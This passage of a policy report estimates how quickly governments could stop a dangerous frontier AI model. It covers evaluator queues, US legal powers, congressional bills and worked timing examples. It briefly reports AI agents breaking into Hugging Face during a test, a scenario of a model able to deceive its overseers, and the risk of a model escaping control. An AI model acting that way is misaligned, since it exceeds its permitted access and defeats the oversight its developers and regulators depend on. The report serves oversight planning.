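Most of the employees in the $84 million version would do work other than reviewing new models, such as writing standards, designing new tests, advising other agencies and representing the United States abroad. IFP sets aside $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, enough for about 39 people. If today's center assigned the same fraction of its staff to testing and monitoring, it would have about seven people doing that work. It probably assigns more, since it had completed over 40 assessments by May, but its other work then has to wait.

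Members of Congress from both parties want to spend more. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Representative Trahan. In June, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the same amount in an amendment to a narrower bill, calling that bill's $20 million "insufficient", but then withdrew the amendment, Roll Call (2026) reported. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The administration's 2027 request, which NIST (2026) presented to its advisers in June, would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million.

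IFP reached its $84 million estimate by pricing a list of tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, and checked it against the staffing of similar organizations. The $100 million is a round number from a legislator, Obernolte, who said it was not yet possible to know exactly what the center would need. The difference between the two figures is small enough to matter little to an estimate of warning time. Neither amount has been enacted, so a planner should use the present budget.

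### Why money alone will not produce evaluators in a month

Even with extra funding, hiring people who can test a model takes time. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even average AI specialists, and hiring is slow, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that government struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. He wants CAISI to attract talented people for limited periods in government, which he calls "tours of duty".

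Trump's Executive Order 14170, from January 2025, set a target of less than 80 days to fill a federal job. Some reviewers will also need security clearances, because the threshold is classified. If a clearance took another 120 days (an invented figure) and the center began recruiting a reviewer on the day a developer gave notice, that reviewer would start work on day 200. By then, with 30 days' notice, the model's first partners would have had it for almost six months.

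The government can borrow people faster than it can hire them. IFP suggests temporary assignments from universities and nonprofits, staff on loan from other agencies, and having other agencies pay the center for evaluations. It calls these measures piecemeal and says they would not be enough even for its limited version. It also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships. NIST can already pay a few senior scientists more than the usual federal maximum, IFP notes. The amendments that Obernolte withdrew in June included one to let the center hire as many technical experts as its mission required, according to the House Science Committee.

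Governments could group reviewers by how soon they can start, as NATO's readiness categories do for forces. Permanent staff could start a review on the day a model arrives. A reserve of outside specialists who already have clearances, signed contracts and approved conflict-of-interest forms could join within a week or two. New recruits would form a third category, since they would take months to be ready and could not help with a model already under review. The reserve has to be in place before the notice comes, and its members have to be available. Many of the best candidates work for developers, which would have to give them leave during what may be the company's busiest weeks. These candidates also could not fairly review models made by their employer or its rivals.

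A reserve is also of limited use if nobody has the authority to call it up, and CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed one director after four days, and another, Chris Fall, left months later.

### A queue for 16 evaluators

A government with enough evaluators for its average workload can still take weeks to start reviewing a model. Suppose developers submit 2.5 models a month and each needs a team of eight evaluators for three weeks. These numbers are invented, but Google alone was releasing nearly two models a month in the fall of 2026.

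The work comes to 2.5 × 8 × 3 = 60 evaluator-weeks a month. A month has about 4.33 weeks, so 16 evaluators can supply 69. They would be busy 87% of the time, and a budget office might reasonably conclude that 16 would be enough.

But models do not arrive evenly. In a quiet month one of the two teams may have nothing to do, and it cannot save that time for the month when four models arrive together. The length of a review varies as well. A standard way to represent this is to assume that models arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews take less than the three-week average and about one in 20 takes more than nine weeks. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the resulting waits for telephone exchanges a century ago:

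average wait = chance that every team is busy ÷ (reviews the teams can finish per week − models arriving per week)

Models arrive at a rate of 2.5 ÷ 4.33 = 0.577 a week. Each team finishes a third of a review per week, so two teams finish 0.667, only 0.09 more than arrives. The chance that every team is busy depends on the average number of teams at work, *a*, which is 0.577 × 3 = 1.73. For *c* teams:

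chance = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = a^c ÷ [c! × (1 − a/c)]

With two teams, B is about 11.1 and the chance of having to wait is 11.1 ÷ (1 + 1.73 + 11.1), or 80%. The average wait for a review to start is 0.80 ÷ 0.09, or about nine weeks, and the review then takes another three weeks.

With 24 evaluators there are three teams. B falls to 2.04, and the chance that all three teams are busy falls to 2.04 ÷ (1 + 1.73 + 1.50 + 2.04), or 33%. Three teams can finish one review a week, 0.42 more than the number that arrive. The average wait is 0.33 ÷ 0.42 weeks, or a little over five days. Adding 50% more evaluators cuts the wait by more than 90% because the spare capacity available to clear a backlog grows almost fivefold.

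The next table adds three variations. Its last two columns show how many reviews would be finished within 30 days of the model's arrival, and how much notice the office would need to finish nine out of ten.

| Case | Time evaluators are busy | Average wait | Complete within 30 days | Notice needed for nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 evaluators | 87% | 9 weeks | 28% | 187 days |
| 24 evaluators | 58% | 5 days | 67% | 59 days |
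| 32 evaluators | 43% | 1 day | 74% | 50 days |
| 16 evaluators, 2 models a month | 69% | Almost 3 weeks | 50% | 90 days |
| 16 evaluators, two-week reviews | 58% | 1 week | 76% | 47 days |

With 16 evaluators, a 30-day notice period fails because of staffing alone. Even if developers gave accurate notice on time and officials had every legal power they wanted, more than half of the models would still be waiting for their review to start on day 30.

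In practice, a queue this long might never form. Under a voluntary framework, a developer could release its model after waiting 30 days. This would shorten the waits, but some models would be released without a completed review. Testers under pressure might also cut every review short, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a delay.

Real reviews probably vary less in length than the exponential assumption implies, since managers can set a stopping date. If every review took exactly three weeks, the average wait with 16 evaluators would fall by roughly half, to about a month. Even then, a typical model's notice period would run out before its review began. Two other simplifications make the results too optimistic. The calculation treats the teams as interchangeable, but a computer intrusion specialist cannot stand in for a biologist. It also assumes that developers act independently,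 whereas they often release models in response to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on September 22.

The third team would cost about $3.6 million a year at IFP's rates, which is little compared with the proposals before Congress. All 24 evaluators would cost about $10.9 million, more than the center's appropriation for 2026. A fourth team would help much less. Once waits are short, most late reviews are late because the review itself takes a long time, and about a quarter of all reviews would run past 30 days even with unlimited staff.

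Shortening reviews helps more than adding the fourth team. If automated tests cut the average review from three weeks to two, 16 evaluators would complete more reviews within 30 days than 32 would at the old speed. Screening would also reduce delays. If a quick check showed that one model in five added nothing dangerous, the number needing a full review would fall from 2.5 to two a month, and the average wait would fall from nine weeks to less than three. Officials could run this check before the 30 days begin, because the order lets developers ask about models that are still in development. But a quick check could miss a skill that appears only after many attempts or with better software around the model.

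By the same arithmetic, waits grow longer as an office's workload increases. At three models a month, 16 evaluators would receive work faster than they could finish it, and the queue would grow indefinitely. With 24 evaluators, the average wait would double to 11 days. If developers release models more often as AI speeds up their research, a notice period that was adequate when officials chose it could become too short even if the rules and staffing stay the same.

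A government choosing a notice period should therefore start with the number of evaluators it has, decide what share of reviews it wants to complete within the period, and work out how many days that takes. The office with 24 evaluators would need 59 days to complete nine in ten reviews. Officials then have to add time to decide, carry out any order and deal with disputes. They could keep the standard period at 30 days and extend it only for the third of models whose reviews take longer, which would spare most developers a longer wait. But the government can rely on an extension only if it can make a developer wait, and the executive order gives it no power to do so.

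## Finding the legal authority and timing its use

Officials need a law to make a developer wait, so the fifth step of the estimate is to find one and work out how long it takes to use. Congress has never passed a law for stopping a frontier model, so American officials have to adapt powers written for other purposes.

### Four existing American powers

The table shows what each power seems to reach. Courts have tested almost none of this on AI.

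| Power | Training | Internal use | Release | Fastest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips sent abroad, foreign staff | Foreign staff only | Foreign users | Hours |
| Emergency economic powers | Foreign customers of US data centers | Little, unless foreigners are involved | Foreign users | A day, if an emergency is already in force |
| Defense Production Act | Information, perhaps computing power | Information | Poor fit | Days |
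| Court injunction | Only if it breaks a law | Only if it breaks a law | Only if it breaks a law | About a day |

Export controls are the fastest authority to use. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license for certain exports without a declared emergency. It can restrict a single company, as it did in June, by notifying the company of an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use or user, and the restriction can start that day. The act exempts these decisions from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A company could still argue in court that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

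These controls fit foreign developers better than American ones, because an American company that trains a model at home with American staff exports nothing. Officials can block chip exports, and on November 16 the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

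The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. *House Document 118-75* contains a precedent for AI, in which President Biden used the existing emergency over cyberattacks to require records and reports on foreigners who used American cloud services, including to train large models.

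IEEPA orders are easier to challenge. The act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers, or its published weights, are informational materials too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that judges will be reluctant to find new powers in it.

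Center for American Progress' *The White House* (2024) lists IEEPA and the Defense Production Act among the powers a president might use on AI, though it offered its proposals to start a discussion. The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities when national defense requires it. It also lets the government collect information from industry, a power Biden used in 2023 to require reports on training. In theory, officials could direct a developer's chips to defense work and leave too few for a training run. A court might see that as a pretext, and controlling general distribution in the civilian market requires a further finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense. Congress renews most of the act's powers for limited periods, so lawyers have to check that they are in force.

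A judge can order a company to stop almost anything, including training a model or using it internally, but the government must first show that the company is probably breaking a law. No federal law forbids training a dangerous model. Perez notes that the only firm enforcement provision in Executive Order 14409 applies after the fact. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

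The nearest precedent for blocking an open-weight release is probably a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge temporarily barred publication on March 9 and issued a longer injunction on March 26. The government could act quickly because the Atomic Energy Act already restricted such information. No comparable law covers model weights. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar material.

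So none of the four powers clearly lets officials stop an American company from training a model or using it internally with American staff. Officials may have to intervene earliest at those stages.

### The legal theory of the June directive

Perez notes that the government has not published the June directive or stated its legal basis, so lawyers have to reconstruct the argument from accounts of the letter. For the argument to hold, export law would have to cover the model or technology in it, and letting a foreign national use the model would have to count as an export. The Commerce Department would then have to find an unacceptable risk that a prohibited user, in this case a foreign military intelligence service, would benefit.

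The second step looks weakest. People who used Fable 5 over the internet received its answers but never got the weights. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the department has generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. The rule on foreign nationals inside the United States covers technology and source code, not the use of a running program. The government could reply that an answer explaining how to break into a network is itself controlled technology. That might justify blocking such answers, but it is a weaker reason to require a license for the whole model.

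Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the powers behind the decision potentially legally questionable and objects that the company had no due process, but leaves open whether the decision was wise. The controls ended after 18 days, so courts had little time to settle the legal questions. Another developer might sue at once, and a judge could suspend the order while the case continued. An estimate that relies on export controls should therefore include a scenario in which the order takes effect within hours but does not last.

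### The proposals in Congress

Several proposals would replace these improvised powers with a specific one. None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How quickly | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order for 45 days, final order for 90 | Development, internal use, release |
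| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Evaluations by independent organizations | Release waits for approval | Release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Government tests, or a serious and immediate danger | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Internal use, release, overly fast development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident | Company reports within 15 days, then the department can act | Systems offered to others |
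| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its own review | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | Release |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report within 72 hours, then the court rules | Release or use |

Targeted News Service published Sen. Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on December 3. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as a full licensing regime. Under a license, a slow review delays the company, so a shortage of testers does not make officials miss their last useful chance to block a release.

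The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, has the opposite default. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In the previous section's invented queue, an office with 24 evaluators finished nine in ten reviews within 59 days, just under the bill's 60-day maximum. With 16 evaluators, that took 187 days, so many models would be released unreviewed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a review requirement run by CAISI would have real force only if the center could keep pace with every frontier release.

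The FRONTIER Act has changed since Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A company that received an order would get an expedited hearing, where the government would have to prove its case, and the Commerce Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk passed. Independent organizations that monitor the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the secretary, but the secretary would not have to act.

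On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws. A week later, the bill text was still unpublished and Obernolte had not signed on. Lau and colleagues report that the revision would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill still gives the government power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

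The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on internal use. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before staff or customers could use them, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill's sponsors are Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D). Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

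The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the accident that prompted it. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which could shorten the time they need to comply with an emergency order. Defying such an order would cost up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

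Anthropic's draft would set the strictest conditions for the government to intervene. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the 72 hours run from the end of an evaluator's assessment. If an assessment takes three weeks and the judge needs two days after the 72 hours, the order comes on day 26.

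The draft also bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That seems right for a case like Fable 5. Under the draft, the department could not have acted by letter, and it would have struggled to show a billion-dollar risk from what looks like a narrow weakness. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the June order was justified. The FRONTIER Act's July text also lets only the Commerce Department restrict a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, but the secretary could act before a judge ruled.

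On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher legislation that would include risk assessments before training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The legislation might also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would give officials time to act before one of the riskiest internal uses begins, but they would still need a way to check that the company was waiting.

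### Creating a power takes longer than using it

The time needed to create a legal power runs from today until a law is in force and someone can carry it out, while the time needed to use it starts when officials learn of a particular model. Confusing the two can make a bill that would allow an order within a day look like a one-day response, even when no such order will be possible for years.

If the SAFE AI Act became law on July 1, 2027 (an invented date), the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start on January 1, 2029, about 25 months from now. If a company planned to release a dangerous model in October 2027, officials could stop it, but the new safety tests would still be 15 months away. They would have to rely on voluntary testing or on other agencies for evidence. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for when strict limits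 will become necessary range from 2027 to 2030, so according to some of them the main provisions would start too late.

Bullock argues that a government cannot build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months. Without the delay, an agency might have duties that it could not yet carry out. Congress could instead stagger the dates, so that notices and access for testers start within weeks and detailed standards start later.

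Nobody can say when the first step will happen. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate majority falls short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. Even if it passes, the department's rules would not be due until 90 days later.

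Once a government has the legal power to intervene, its estimate of the warning it needs for every later model no longer has to include the time taken to create that power. Until then, planners should either use the powers already in force or treat the intervention as unavailable.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration prefers commitments that need no new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, set the December 31 deadline for developers to hire the outside auditors promised in September's voluntary accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

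Auditors could start work within weeks, well before any of the bills would take effect, and they might find a danger that officials would otherwise miss. But they report to a committee of the company's board, and hiring them gives the government no power to intervene. Schiff argues that the profit motive and pressure from competitors make such promises hard to keep. A company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet seen a model. In estimates made this winter, auditors might slightly reduce the detection delay, but they do not shorten the time the government needs to obtain legal authority.

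### Europe and Britain

The European Commission already has the authority the American bills would create, at least for models on the EU market. Under the AI Act, it can require safeguards on a general-purpose model only after an evaluation finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The developer can respond before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

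The act sets no overall deadline for these steps. A cooperative developer might withdraw a model within days, but one that objected could keep offering it while the case continued. The act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers must notify the Commission early about the largest models, but the Commission has little power to stop a training run or a company's internal research in California. A withdrawal would protect people in the EU, but the model would stay available elsewhere.

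Britain has no law designed to stop a frontier model, and its AI Security Institute can test models but has no power to give developers orders. In an extreme case, ministers could try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. The regulations can start immediately but lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. A worrying test result probably would not qualify. Any order would mostly affect British users and staff in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London, because most frontier developers keep their models on servers abroad.

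### Few laws say how to stop a model

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. American state laws require reports, assessments or disclosure, but do not let officials halt a running model. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging among regulators that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That may help explain the gap, since officials can learn about a danger through a framework without having the power to act on it.

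A lack of rules for resuming also causes delays. In June 2026, no procedure specified which agencies had to approve Anthropic's fix or what evidence they would accept, and it took 18 days to lift the controls. If a government wrote those conditions into its order, the company would know what it had to do to resume.

Legal authority is only part of what officials need. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of those. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Reported incidents are not a random sample, but the difference is plausible. An agent may be using several companies' computers at once, so an order to its developer may not stop all of its activity.

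Perez therefore recommends emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and a duty to keep a working means of stopping them at each site. Officials may then need to prepare several orders together. If they prepare the developer's order first and only then discover which cloud companies are involved, they start on the orders to those companies days late.

### Speed against evidence and appeal

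The argument for speed is that a government can lift a mistaken order but cannot recall weights that are already online, even if it later wins in court. Early evidence is also often incomplete, and a developer could stall by disputing it until after the release.

The argument for requiring evidence, notice and appeal is that officials can make mistakes that do great harm to a company and its users, and may have other motives. The letter Anthropic received in June gave no specific details of the concern, so the company could not easily correct an error or fix the right problem. The same administration had banned the company from the Pentagon four months earlier. A written finding and an independent judge would have made it easier to test the suspicion that the June order was retaliation, which the earlier ban doesn't show by itself. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block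 unsafe deployments if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

How much a hearing costs in time depends on how early officials know. If a developer gives 30 days' notice, a judge can hear both sides before release and the public loses nothing. The conflict is sharpest when officials have hours. Acting before a hearing is then worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

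Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that an immediate order would prevent and an order after the hearing would not, and *C* is the loss from stopping a harmless model until the hearing. If *p* is 10%, *H* has to be more than nine times *C* to justify an immediate order. *H* is a few days of harm for a closed model already in use, but for an open-weight model about to go online it includes any harm people do with the model from then on. The case for issuing the order before the hearing is therefore much stronger for an open-weight release.

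### A temporary order with prompt review

A temporary order could preserve most of the speed while giving the company an early chance to respond. U.S. federal judges can already issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days and can usually be extended only once. A version for AI might follow this schedule, which uses invented dates.

| Day | Step | What the government must show |
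|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect and the company gets the evidence | A written finding of serious and imminent harm |
| 5 | A judge hears both sides | Credible evidence, even if tests are incomplete |
| 25 | Testers report their results | Not applicable |
| 30 | The judge extends the order or it ends | Harm is likely, and the company's fix is not enough |

The first hearing takes place before testers can finish, so the judge can only decide whether the concern is serious enough to justify a short delay. A 30-day limit leaves time for the three weeks a focused review seems to take, plus a few days for the judge. A 14-day limit would have expired in June 2026 while the agencies were still testing Anthropic's changes.

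A longer order is safer for the government but does more harm when officials are wrong. The two periods in the FRONTIER Act's July text add up to 135 days if the secretary uses both in full. That is slightly longer than the four months in which an equivalent open-weight model might appear, so an order meant to prevent misuse might achieve little by the end.

Prompt review also requires preparation. The judge would need a security clearance or cleared technical advisers, and the company would need lawyers and engineers who could see the evidence. If the government arranged this only after issuing the order, the hearing on day 5 would probably be delayed. Officials might also get used to issuing temporary orders on weak evidence, knowing that a company would rather negotiate than contest the order for a month. Publishing the written findings, with secrets removed, would let outsiders notice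 this pattern.

The law also has to cover what happens if the tests are late. For a closed model, the order could simply end, because officials could still ask for a new one if the results were bad. For an open-weight model, letting the order lapse would allow an upload that nobody could reverse, so the case for keeping it in force until the judge rules is stronger. But if a lack of staff left the government's testers with a long queue, the order could block a harmless model for months. A firm final deadline would limit this, but developers would sometimes be able to release a model before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

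## Combining the estimates: three worked examples

The last step is to add up the delays and compare the total with the available time. The examples below do this for a domestic release, a developer's internal use of a model, and a foreign release. Numbers labeled "sourced" are based on the events and rules described so far, while those labeled "assumed" are guesses that a planner would have to replace.

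### A closed release with 30 days' notice

An American developer tells the government about a new closed model 30 days before outside partners get it, the longest period Executive Order 14409 provides for. Officials want to be able to stop the release and plan to use an existing power such as export controls.

| Step | Days | Basis | Finishes, one step at a time | Finishes, drafting during the review |
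|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for testers | 5 | Assumed, from the invented office with 24 evaluators | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Review the model | 21 | Sourced, roughly, from reviews in 2026 | Day 26 | Day 26 |
| Decide | 3 | Assumed | Day 29 | Day 29 |
| Draft the order | 3 | Assumed | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Issue the order | 1 | Assumed | Day 33 | Day 30 |
| Developer complies | 1 | Sourced, rounded up from under five hours in June 2026 | Day 34 | Day 31 |

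If officials take the steps one at a time, the legal order takes four days, and the model is released four days before the developer has to comply. If lawyers write the order while the testers work, only the day for issuing it remains after testing. The total falls to 31 days, which is still one day too long.

The critical path now runs through the wait, the review, the decision, the issuing of the order and compliance, but no longer through drafting. *Best Practice 6* in the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) scheduling guidance uses "float" to mean the time a task can slip before it delays the whole project. The draft is ready on day 8 and isn't needed until day 29, so it has 21 days of float, and more lawyers would not get the order out any sooner.

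This works only if lawyers can write most of the order before they see the test results. If the results surprise them and they need two days to rewrite it, the total rises to 33 days.

GAO also points out that the critical path may include mundane tasks and leave out important ones. Here the mundane task is the five-day wait. If the office reserved a team for the day the notice arrives, the total would fall to 26 days, leaving four to spare. That probably costs less than speeding up the review, although the reserved team might sit idle for a few days beforehand.

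The model is closed, so an order that took effect a day late would only mean that a few partners had access for a day.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

None of these steps will take exactly the time in the table, so a better estimate gives each one a shortest, a most likely and a longest time. The shortest and longest times in the next table are all assumed. The calculation also assumes that probability rises steadily from the shortest time to the most likely, then falls steadily to the longest.

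| Step | Shortest | Most likely | Longest | Average | Standard deviation | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 11.8 |
| Review | 14 | 21 | 40 | 25.0 | 5.5 | 33.0 |
| Decide | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Issue | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Comply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Whole response | 16 | 31 | 72 | 39.7 | 6.8 | 48.7 |

The standard deviation measures how much a step varies. The 90th percentile is the time a step stays within nine times out of ten.

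Adding the most likely times gives 31 days, but the average total is almost 40. Most steps can run over by much more than they can finish early, so a plan built from most likely times is too optimistic. With these ranges, officials would finish within the 30-day notice period only about 7% of the time.

Adding up the last column for the five steps gives 57 days, eight more than the true 90th percentile of the total. Each step has a one-in-ten chance of running past its 90th percentile, but all five rarely do so on the same model (the chance is one in 100,000 if the steps are independent). Usually a slow review goes with an ordinary decision, or a long wait with a quick review, so some of the delays cancel out. GAO's *Allocating, Phasing, and Converting a Risk Adjusted Cost Estimate* warns of the same error in budgets, where the 80th percentiles of the parts add up to more than the 80th percentile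 of the whole.

Planners normally find the total by simulation. A computer draws a random time for each step, adds them up, repeats this thousands of times and reports the total that 90% of the runs stayed within. A formula gives nearly the same answer here. When the steps are independent, their averages add up, and so do the squares of their standard deviations:

standard deviation of the total = √(3.3² + 5.5² + 1.9² + 0.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 6.8 days

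For a total with this shape, the 90th percentile is about 1.34 standard deviations above the average, or 39.7 + 1.34 × 6.8 ≈ 49 days.

Real steps are seldom independent. A shortage of experts slows both the review and the decision, and a hostile developer can slow everything. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* cites a federal handbook that recommends assuming a correlation of 0.3 when there are no data. A correlation of 0 means that the steps are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together exactly. At 0.3, the 90th percentile for the total rises to about 51 days. Planning for 57 days, the sum of the steps' separate percentiles, would be right only if the correlation were 1.

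Steps that run in parallel add another risk of delay, because the next step has to wait for the slowest. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two parallel tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is 36%. If five agencies must all clear a decision and each has a 90% chance of doing so by the deadline, the chance that all five make it is 59%. The path most likely to delay a project also may not be the critical path in the original plan, according to GAO's *Critical Path Management*. For example, the drafting has three weeks of float, but that would not help if the lawyers discovered on day 25 that the power they were counting on did not apply.

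Officials can use the ranges to choose the margin in the timing test. The single-number plan takes 31 days and the 90th percentile is 49, so a government that wants to be in time nine times out of ten needs 18 days of margin. That margin covers ordinary variation, but not events left out of the ranges, such as a lawsuit. It also depends on managers ending every review by day 40. In the queue calculation, where some reviews could run for months, the wait and the review alone needed 59 days.

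### Internal use with no release date

In the second example, a developer's staff start using a newly finished model on day 0, and it greatly speeds up their AI research. Officials want to limit this use before the model starts helping to train its successor, which is assumed to happen on day 60. The developer may never release the model publicly, so officials cannot rely on a launch date to know when to examine it.

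Suppose the response takes 15 days. Assessment takes ten of them, because officials need to establish how the company is using the model rather than everything it can do. The other steps take three days, one day and one day, as before. A ten-day margin brings the total to 25 days, not counting any delay in detection. All of these figures are assumptions except the one day for compliance. The legal power is also an assumption, and creating it would probably require a new law.

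| How officials find out | Detection delay | Basis | Total needed | Available time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary, worst case | 90 | Sourced, from the SB 53 schedule | 115 | 60 | 55 days short |
| An evaluator's published report | 44 | Sourced, from METR's Hugging Face investigation | 69 | 60 | 9 days short |
| Monthly interviews with staff, on average | 15 | Assumed | 40 | 60 | 20 days to spare |
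| An evaluator calls an official | 7 | Assumed | 32 | 60 | 28 days to spare |
| Notice 14 days before the use starts | 0 | Assumed | 25 | 74 | 49 days to spare |

The interviews are a proposal from Wasil and colleagues, who recommend that a government agency regularly talk to employees at frontier companies, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, the developer's own tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company uses it anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Many employees know about the danger, so an official who interviewed them every month could learn of it.

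Speeding up the response does little for a government that depends on the quarterly summary. Cutting the response from 15 days to five would still leave it 45 days short in the worst case. In a typical case, the use might begin at any point in the quarter, so the detection delay could be anything from 0 to 90 days. Without the margin, officials who need 15 days to respond would be in time in half of cases, and officials who could respond instantly would be in time in only two-thirds. Officials with a monthly summary would always be in time, even with the 15-day response, as long as the summary was accurate and someone read it on arrival.

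The summary would also have to contain the right information, and SB 53 does not specify what that is. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, the pace of improvement in algorithms, and how the company decides to widen a model's internal use. The last may be the most useful for timing, because a company makes that decision before the wider use starts.

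If the model doubled the speed of research and the successor's training started on day 30, a call from an evaluator would come two days too late, while two weeks' notice before the use began would leave 19 days to spare. At ten times the speed, training would start on day 6, and two weeks' notice would be five days short. A rule that made the company wait at least 25 days between giving notice and starting the use would work at any speed, because the model couldn't shorten the wait. The 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested would be more than enough if the company complied.

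### An open-weight release abroad

In the third example, a foreign developer plans to publish the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. American intelligence learns of the plan 20 days before the upload. That figure is assumed, and the real warning time could be anything from zero to several months.

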